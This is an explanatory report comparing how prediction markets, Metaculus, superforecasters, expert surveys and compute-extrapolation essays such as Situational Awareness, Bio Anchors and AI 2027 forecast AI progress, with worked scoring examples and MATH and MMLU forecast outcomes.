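# Compute-counting forecasts of AI progress compared with prediction markets, expert surveys and sceptics, 2023 to 2026

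## The forecasters and how their errors are measured

Four kinds of forecaster made predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems would be able to do in the years 2023 to 2026, or about the money, computing power and jobs that would go with them. Compute counters extrapolate the growth of computing power and infer from it what AI will do. Crowds of forecasters enter probabilities on websites or trade on them in markets, and organisers sometimes recruit the most accurate into tournaments. AI researchers and other experts answer surveys. Sceptics expect progress to stall, or to matter less than its promoters think. Because all four made predictions about the same few years and often the same milestones, comparing their errors can show which of them expected progress too early or too late, and on what kind of milestone.

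The forecasts compared here include a market price, a website's median, a curve averaged over hundreds of questionnaires and a trend line extended into the future. These are different kinds of number, so part of the gap between two groups can come from how each produces its figure.

### Platforms and markets

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people estimate the chances of future events. Forecasters give a single probability for a yes-or-no question, and spread probability over the possible answers for a question about a number or a date. The question's author sets out in advance what would count as each outcome, and administrators settle the question once the outcome is known.

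Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a Community Prediction, which is their median, or middle value, with more weight given to recent forecasts. In an example from the platform's help page, Alex puts an event at 80% and Bailey at 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, and the prediction drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, leaving 80% and 20%, it falls to 50% even though nobody has entered a new forecast. Such jumps are smaller with thousands of forecasters, but on a question with few forecasters a small shift may mean very little. Metaculus also hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

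A prediction market's forecast comes from the price at which people trade a contract. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and its price is 30 cents. Someone who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain ten cents per contract by buying, while someone who believes it is 20% has a reason to sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and observers read the price where the two balance as a probability. Polymarket and Kalshi run such markets with real money, and Manifold mostly uses play money.

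Metaculus is not strictly a prediction market, though journalists often call it one. Its staff explain the difference in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Forecasters there buy no shares and stake no money, and compete for rankings, medals and tournament prizes. In a market, a trader who is very sure can bet more and so move the price further, whereas each Metaculus forecaster has one forecast, however sure they are. The essay *Metaculus and medians* relays the complaint that a stranger's guess counts as much as an expert's forecast, then gives the case for using the median, which is mostly unaffected by absurd answers.

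Market prices for distant events are distorted because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar payable in four years is worth about 85 cents today. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening by then should pay no more than 43 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it does, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Treating that price as a probability would understate her belief by seven percentage points.

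### Superforecasters and the XPT

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both records are based largely on geopolitical questions with short horizons, so whether the skill carries over to machine learning has to be judged from the AI forecasts.

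The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave superforecasters many questions outside their usual territory. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The experts specialised in threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so only some worked on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), participants had an incentive to be accurate and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

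*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views over four months of argument. This is convenient for comparing forecasters because the two groups' medians remain separate forecasts. However, the experts' median may be the less representative one. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

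The XPT had 172 questions, with horizons from 2024 to the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of them had known outcomes by mid-2025. Only some of those 38 are about AI, and the rest cover bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so the tournament provides limited evidence on AI forecasting. But each forecast is precise, with a date, a number and a written rule for deciding the answer.

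### Surveys: ESPAI and LEAP

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) polls people who publish AI research. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) present the 2023 edition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It followed similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses, and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid attracting people with strong opinions on it, and they checked for response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Participants could collect $50 regardless of how accurate their forecasts were.

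To keep the questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only some of the questions. Each person judged four of the 39 specific tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. Each answer consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years until each would be reached. The other half received fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities.

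Grace and colleagues turned each person's three points into a full forecast by fitting a curve to them. They used the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100% over time. Its two parameters control how soon and how steeply it climbs. They then averaged everybody's curves, year by year. The survey's headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

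An average of respondents' probability curves summarises the spread of their views, and its median can be a date that few of them would give. In an invented example, Ann gives a 50% chance of the milestone within 5 years and 98% within 15, while Ben gives 2% within 15 years and doesn't reach 50% until year 40. Their average at year 15 is 50%, so the headline forecast is 15 years. That is neither respondent's median, and it is well below 22.5 years, the midpoint of the two medians.

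The wording of the question matters at least as much. For high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), the fixed-probability respondents gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the fixed-horizon respondents within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. Wording alone therefore gives an ESPAI date for a distant milestone a wide margin of error. The gap should be smaller in years for nearer milestones, but there is little reason to think it disappears.

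ESPAI respondents also forecast when a task will become *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. No public event marks that moment, but once a system performs the task, it is clear that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps a year or more earlier. If the forecast date is later than the demonstration, the forecast was too late by at least the time between the two.

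The institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to try to fix several of these weaknesses. Murphy and colleagues launched it in June 2025, and by the first report that November, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants get five or six new questions about every month, with background figures and written rules for settling each answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are extra prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

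For quantities, LEAP asks each person for a median and for 25th and 75th percentiles. Forecasters can then be tested on how close their medians are to the outcomes, and on whether about half of all outcomes fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles, as they should if forecasters judge their own uncertainty well. The panel's published median does not show how much the experts disagree. In the first three waves, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

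People who join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for such differences and report that the results barely change.

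One LEAP question asks what percentage of panellists will, at the end of 2030, describe the pace of progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues report the average answers as probabilities, but the answers are forecasts of vote shares. A panellist who is 99% sure that a third of her colleagues will choose "rapid" should still enter 33%.

Because the panel is surveyed repeatedly, it can show how opinions change. Wave 4, on AI research and development, ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*). Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Wave 9 followed in May and June 2026.

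### Compute counters and sceptics

A compute counter starts from a chart of effective compute, which combines growth in the computing power used for training with gains from better algorithms. The forecaster measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, extends it a few years, and infers what a system with that much effective compute could do. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The method produces a date or a quantity. To give a probability as well, the author has to judge how likely the trend is to hold and how likely more compute is to produce the expected abilities. There is also no crowd of forecasters whose errors might cancel out.

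The other forecasters also consider computing power. XPT participants forecast some of the inputs to two earlier compute-based models, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one by the research group Epoch AI. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents estimated that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, but that halving the other inputs would have slowed it almost as much. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress, but note that the many answers of 0% and 100% suggest some people misread the question.

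Sceptics' errors are the hardest to measure, because sceptics share no method and many of them argue in essays that give no dates or numbers. Some of their claims are that AI's abilities will stop growing at the recent rate, and others are that the economic effect will be modest however capable AI becomes. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that the gains will be small. An AI winning an olympiad medal is evidence about the first kind of claim but hardly any about Acemoglu's, which has to be tested against productivity figures. If a sceptic has made a bet or named a year, the error can be measured as well as any other forecaster's. Otherwise there is no error to compute, and it would be unfair to attribute a number to the sceptic.

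### Dates, probabilities and quantities

Forecasts of a date, a probability and a quantity need different measures of error.

The error in a forecast date is the number of years by which it was early or late. Suppose that in January 2023 a panel's median date for an AI to pass some exam is July 2028, and a system passes in January 2026. The forecast was two and a half years late, so it underestimated progress. The panel expected a wait of five and a half years and the actual wait was three, so it overestimated the wait by a factor of about 1.8. The same two-and-a-half-year error would be small for a milestone thirty years away. If instead no system has passed by December 2026, a forecast of January 2025 is at least 23 months early, and the July 2028 forecast has no measurable error yet.

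For a probability, the two usual measures are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability given to the event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for all others, so higher is better.

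A hypothetical forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI will win a certain competition by the end of 2025. If the AI wins, her Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and her logarithmic score is ln 0.2 = −1.61. If it does not, the scores are 0.04 and ln 0.8 = −0.22.

| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log score, event happens | Log score, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
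| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 5% get similar Brier scores but very different logarithmic scores. The choice of measure therefore matters most for forecasters who nearly ruled something out. Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction across all questions that resolved in 2021. A more elaborate model that weighted users by their track record scored 0.107.

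Both measures are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering the probability she believes. Not every scoring rule is proper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability given to the correct outcome, applied to whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but entering 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule the honest answer scores higher, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

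A ratio is the natural measure of error for quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue or computing power, because it treats a forecast of half the true value and one of twice the true value as equally wrong. If a forecaster expects an AI company to earn $40 billion in a year and it earns $100 billion, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 of an order of magnitude. Ratios suit benchmark scores badly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a maximum score of 100%, and the ratio depends on whether one counts correct or wrong answers. If the forecast is 50% and the outcome is 80%, the ratio is 1.6 for correct answers but 2.5 for wrong ones. The difference is 30 percentage points either way.

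### Surprises, and forecasts from different years

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens. If she correctly gives each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will occur. Metaculus cautions that scores on single questions tell little. The usual check is calibration over many questions, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen.

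An event that a forecaster thought unlikely is still evidence about her accuracy when it happens, and the strength of that evidence depends on the probabilities her rivals gave. If she gave the event 5% and another forecaster gave it 50%, an observer who initially trusted them equally should favour him by ten to one if it happens. If it doesn't happen, the observer should favour her, but only by about two to one (95% against 50%).

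Several surprises in a row are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one, but much weaker than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Four unrelated events at 5% each all happen about once in 160,000 tries, but AI milestones are related. One unexpectedly good training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science within months, in which case four misses are closer to one miss counted four times. Metaculus typically changes the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments for a similar reason.

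Median dates need the same caution. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, so half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates. One early arrival is therefore normal, but if nearly everything on a long list arrives early, the forecasts are probably biased.

A list of forecast errors is misleading unless it includes the milestones nobody has reached. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten milestones a median date of 2033 and a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and two happened by then. Those two appear to have come about seven years earlier than she forecast, and the other eight have no measurable error yet, although two out of ten is exactly what she predicted. In late 2026, a forecast of 2033 can be shown to be too late but not too early, and a forecast of 2027 for a milestone not yet reached cannot be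 shown to be too early. The available evidence is therefore biased against forecasters who gave later dates and in favour of those who gave earlier ones.

Metaculus has a version of this problem with questions that can resolve early only as a yes, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. It therefore averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life and counts the days after an early resolution as zero. Otherwise, a forecaster could start with a high probability, score well if the event happened soon, and lower the probability near the deadline if it hadn't.

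The time-averaged score also depends on when a forecaster made each prediction. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. On a rescaled logarithmic scale, where 50% scores 0 and 100% scores 100, her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. Her last forecast alone would have scored 68.

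Published AI forecasts rarely come with such a record. XPT participants finished in October 2022, ESPAI respondents answered a year later, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already in use, Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024, and the LEAP panel began in mid-2025. A later forecast of a result at the end of 2025 should be more accurate even if the forecaster is no more skilled. Suppose a benchmark score is 10% in mid-2022, 72% in mid-2025 and 80% at the end of 2025. A forecaster who predicted 50% in 2022 missed by 30 points, and one who predicted 75% in mid-2025 missed by 5. Yet the first forecaster predicted 40 of the 70 points the score had still to rise, and the second only 3 of the remaining 8.

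One way to allow for the head start is to compare each forecast with what a simple rule would have predicted on the same day. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the 38 resolved XPT questions, using a no-change rule and a rule that extends the current trend. Individual participants beat neither. The group medians, which were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. AI benchmark scores changed quickly in those years, so the trend rule is a harder test of forecasts about them than the no-change rule.

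## How counting orders of magnitude becomes a dated forecast

The trend rule that XPT participants failed to beat needs only a series of past values. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) also begins by extending a trend, the growth of effective compute. But he then has to predict what AI will be able to do with that much compute, which no past series measures.

### From GPT-4 to the end of 2027

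Aschenbrenner looks at three sources of progress between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and extends each to the end of 2027.

One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. He takes his figures from Epoch AI, which estimates about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Over about fifteen years, the training compute of leading systems had grown by roughly half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, or slightly more than threefold.

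Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In image recognition, the saving between 2012 and 2021 again came to about 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, though with wider margins of error and without some recent gains that the leading companies had kept secret. A tenfold saving counts the same as a computer ten times as large, so the two rates add up:

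log₁₀(E₁ / E₀) = (c + a) × (t₁ − t₀)

Here *E₀* and *E₁* are effective compute in the years *t₀* and *t₁*, *c* is the yearly growth of training compute in OOMs, and *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms, also in OOMs. If *c* and *a* are both 0.5, effective compute grows tenfold a year.

Four years at that rate give 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, gives a best guess of about 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000. Most of the difference arises because the period is longer than four years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost 4.8 years before the end of 2027, and OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, 5.3 years before the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner also allows for compute to grow faster than the trend. He thinks 2 more OOMs of compute are very likely by the end of 2027 and 3 are plausible.

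| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The last row has no numbers because Aschenbrenner gives no total for unhobbling. He finds its gains hard to put on the same scale, but thinks they are at least roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms. Some of his examples have multipliers, but these come from different tests, so it would make little sense to multiply them together. Getting a model to reason step by step could help on mathematics problems as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. In another experiment, people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model over a hundred times larger without that training.

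The largest potential gain he describes comes from letting models think longer. By his estimate, GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, the equivalent of a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens, 4 OOMs more, would correspond to several months of thinking. In the board game Hex, researchers found that 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that ratio, 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, and the total for 2027 would be 8 OOMs instead of 5.

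Later events suggest that this unnumbered term mattered a great deal. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an essay on an older compute-based forecast, estimates that GPT-5 used at most about 1 OOM more training compute than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had gained about 2. It attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI to longer thinking, which a forecaster who counted only training compute would have missed.

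The sum could also be too high. Companies were running out of internet text to train on, and Aschenbrenner cites research showing that repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expects companies to get past this "data wall", but sees a real chance that it will stall progress.

### From orders of magnitude to abilities

Aschenbrenner translates OOMs into abilities by comparing each model with a child. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences, which would be impressive for a preschooler. GPT-3 wrote simple poems and did basic arithmetic, like a child in elementary school. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams, so he calls it a smart high-schooler. He argues that if about 5 OOMs separate the preschooler from the high-schooler, another 5 should bring a second jump of the same size, and the result could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.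 He calls such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The OOMs in this argument are measurable, even if estimates of GPT-4's training compute differ by a factor of five. The step from OOMs to abilities is an analogy, which he himself calls "highly imperfect". No common unit measures the gap from preschool to high school and the gap from high school to a research job, so nobody can check whether 5 more OOMs would produce an equal gain. He also chose the labels after seeing what the models could do.

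A further problem is that exams take far less time than the projects that make up a job. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few minutes, while a high-school student can work on a project for weeks. The ability to do most of an engineer's work would therefore have to come from unhobbling, which the forecast does not quantify.

Two footnotes contain the best defence of the step. In one, Aschenbrenner argues that models have improved steadily with effective compute over more than 15 OOMs. In the other, he answers the objection that this holds only for predicting text by pointing out that OpenAI found a consistent trend in GPT-4's performance on coding problems over 6 OOMs of compute, and that other researchers found similar trends on other tasks once they chose a suitable measure. This is good evidence that more effective compute will raise test scores,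 but much weaker evidence about what score a model would need to replace an engineer.

Aschenbrenner has another argument for an early date, which doesn't rely on comparing models to schoolchildren. If nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, he says, the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs rather than years. The world is passing through OOMs unusually fast this decade, and growth must slow in the 2030s, when spending can no longer rise so quickly. Many of the possible thresholds therefore fall within a few years of each other.

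The argument makes this decade the most likely one for AGI without making AGI likely by the end of 2027, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AGI needs anywhere from 0 to 20 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every value equally likely, and that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from 2023 to 2032 and by a quarter of an OOM a year afterwards. The chance of AGI arriving is then 5% in each year before 2032 and 1.25% in each later year. The median arrival year is 2036, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only about 24%.

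Aschenbrenner focuses on AI research because he expects AI to automate it before jobs that need robots or laboratories. Researchers can do the work entirely on a computer, and some of the field's biggest advances were simple changes to a few lines of code.

### From AI researchers to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's dates after 2027 come from a second calculation. He expects AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by then, which at 2024 prices could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour, so this output would equal the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if companies kept half the chips for experiments. If this many automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the yearly gain would rise from 0.5 to 5 orders of magnitude, enough to repeat the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in a single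 year.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is a judgement, and the strongest objection he reports came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models. Bradbury attributes this to a lack of computing power for experiments, and a hundred million AI researchers would have to share a limited supply too. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and didn't know the companies' unpublished methods. He accepts that computing power is the most important bottleneck, so he expects a millionfold increase in research effort to produce only a tenfold speed-up.

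### The dated commitments

*Situational Awareness* contains many forecasts besides the one for 2027. The table lists the main ones by kind, with Aschenbrenner's own hedges. An H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres in 2024, and a cluster is a group of chips that can train one model together.

| Kind | Date | Forecast | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2025–26 | AI outpaces college graduates and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | "or so", for the PhDs |
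| Capability | 2027 | AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | "strikingly plausible" |
| Capability | 2027–28 | Agents start to automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely | None on the date |
| Capability | By 2030 | Superintelligence, AI much smarter than people | Bottlenecks could add a year or two |
| Money | Late 2024 or early 2025 | OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of about $10 billion a year | If the trend holds |
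| Money | 2025 | Nvidia's revenue exceeds $200 billion | None ("pretty obvious") |
| Money | Mid-2026 | One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | "Very naively extrapolating" |
| Money | 2026 | World investment in AI reaches about $500 billion a year | Rough calculation |
| Money | 2027 | World investment in AI exceeds $1 trillion a year | "could be" |
| Machines | 2026 | Largest training cluster equals about 1 million H100s and draws 1 gigawatt | Rough calculation |
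| Machines | 2026 | AI's power demand equals 5% of US electricity production | Rough calculation; some demand is abroad |
| Machines | 2028 | Largest cluster equals about 10 million H100s and draws 10 gigawatts | Rough calculation |
| Machines | 2030 | Largest cluster costs over $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts | Rough calculation |
| Politics | By mid-2026 | Key AGI secrets leak to the Chinese government | Unless security improves |
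| Politics | 2026–27 | Alarm about AI spreads in Washington | "or so" |
| Politics | 2027–28 | The US government runs some form of AGI project | May stop short of nationalisation |

Aschenbrenner also describes a slower path to superintelligence, in which AI speeds up the work of AI researchers by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 the year after, and 10 or more in 2028 or 2029. These figures are useful to later readers because they quantify the speedup before full automation.

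The essay forecasts $100 billion in revenue by the middle of 2026, but its own growth rate gives December 2026. It assumes that revenue doubles every six months, as OpenAI's did when it rose from $1 billion a year in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Growing from $2 billion to $100 billion at that rate takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months. The essay is also inconsistent about who earns the money. One chapter forecasts that a single company will reach $100 billion, while another forecasts that AI will bring in over $100 billion a year for "big tech companies", which could mean their combined revenue.

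Aschenbrenner attaches no probabilities to these dates. He calls the whole story the "single most likely scenario" for the decade and says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. The most likely scenario is a mode, and the median can be years later, as the invented example above shows, so it would be unfair to treat 2027 as his median. Yet he also writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", which is much stronger than "strikingly plausible".

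### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, is closer to a pure compute count. According to Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra estimated how fast the AI industry was gaining computing power and how much AGI would need, then calculated the date by division. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so if AGI needed 10³⁵ FLOP (an invented threshold), 12 OOMs remained in 2020. AGI would then arrive in 2032 if effective compute grew by 1 OOM a year, or in 2050 if it grew by 0.4 OOMs a year.

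Cotra derived the threshold from biology by averaging several estimates, or anchors. One anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, more than 90% of it in nematode worms. A more plausible anchor starts from the computing power of a human brain and assumes that the AI learns from tasks lasting hours to days. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the brain anchor would barely change the result.

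*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging estimates does not help if they have no connection to the quantity being estimated. In its example, a calculation has five factors, each off by about a factor of two. The errors partly cancel, so the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one of the factors is meaningless, so is the answer. The essay supports the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people who don't understand how intelligence works cannot estimate how much computing it needs. The objection applies at least as well to Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren. His threshold of about 5 OOMs above GPT-4 has no more theory behind it than Cotra's, although he had a much more capable model to look at when he chose it.

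Cotra's report gives a probability distribution over dates, centred on the 2050s, rather than a scenario, so its headline date is a median. Alexander considers the report's premises impressively correct and its conclusion about twenty years too late. That error is provisional because it is measured against what forecasters expect now. Some of it may come from her growth rates. One estimate in her report is that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a fixed task every 13 to 36 months, whereas Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs a year means a halving about every seven months.

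### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends least of the three on counting compute. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, called its time horizon. One of the forecast's two methods extends the trend in time horizons. The other estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

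Time horizons relate AI progress to jobs better than school years do, because the hours a skilled person needs for a task can be measured. Forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon a job requires and whether doubling times will shrink. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years and the horizon becomes infinite, which cannot happen with a constant doubling time. An appendix to the forecast examines how much this choice matters.

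Compute is still part of the argument in AI 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, discusses the growth of effective compute alongside time horizons in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* also mentions a report that Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo described AI 2027 as building on Cotra's model, but replacing the biological anchors with his own estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

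The scenario's authors treated 2027 as the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and in May 2025 Lifland lengthened his timelines after criticism of the model. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the project, used the RE-Bench method with its own inputs and got a median of January 2032. Its report *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* (2025) puts the median at November 2033 after allowing for considerations outside the model. Since the same method can give dates so far apart, much of the forecast evidently depends on judgements about the inputs.

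By 2026 the AI 2027 team had moved further from counting compute. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, and each author chooses how to weight them. It also draws on uplift and AI companies' revenue. The dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the forecasts too early.

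## School and university exam benchmarks: MATH and MMLU

Exam scores provide the earliest check on the forecasters' accuracy. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, started a contest to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Metaculus users and XPT participants later forecast scores on the same two tests.

### The tests

MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, who must work out an answer rather than choose one from a list. An invented example is to find how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 4. The answer is 25. The test's creators tried it on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%. The best model in early 2021 scored about 7%.

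MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school level to professional exams. In an invented example, a patient has too little thyroid hormone but a high level of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and the test-taker must choose whether the fault is probably in the thyroid, the pituitary gland, the hypothalamus or the adrenal gland. The answer is the thyroid. Guessing gives a score of about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and the test's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

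QuALITY, which XPT participants also forecast, tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages.

### Forecasts made in 2021

Steinhardt commissioned his forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on the two exams and two computer vision tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

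| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

Both exam results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had predicted a MATH score of 52% for June 2025, and AI nearly reached that score three years early.

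The MATH error in 2022 was so large partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecast came due. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast slightly too high. But that would only have postponed a large error, because Hypermind's forecast for June 2023 was 21% and the outcome was 69.6%.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 people, or about $80 each over four years, and the website limited how wide a range they could enter. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, whom he paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026. Machine learning researchers were probably no better. Steinhardt had found Hypermind's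 forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high, and he thinks he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

### Forecasts made in 2022

After the first results, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour making their own forecasts, which he set out in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The table compares them with other forecasts made in July 2022 for June 2023. The trend row is a straight-line extrapolation of earlier scores.

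| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

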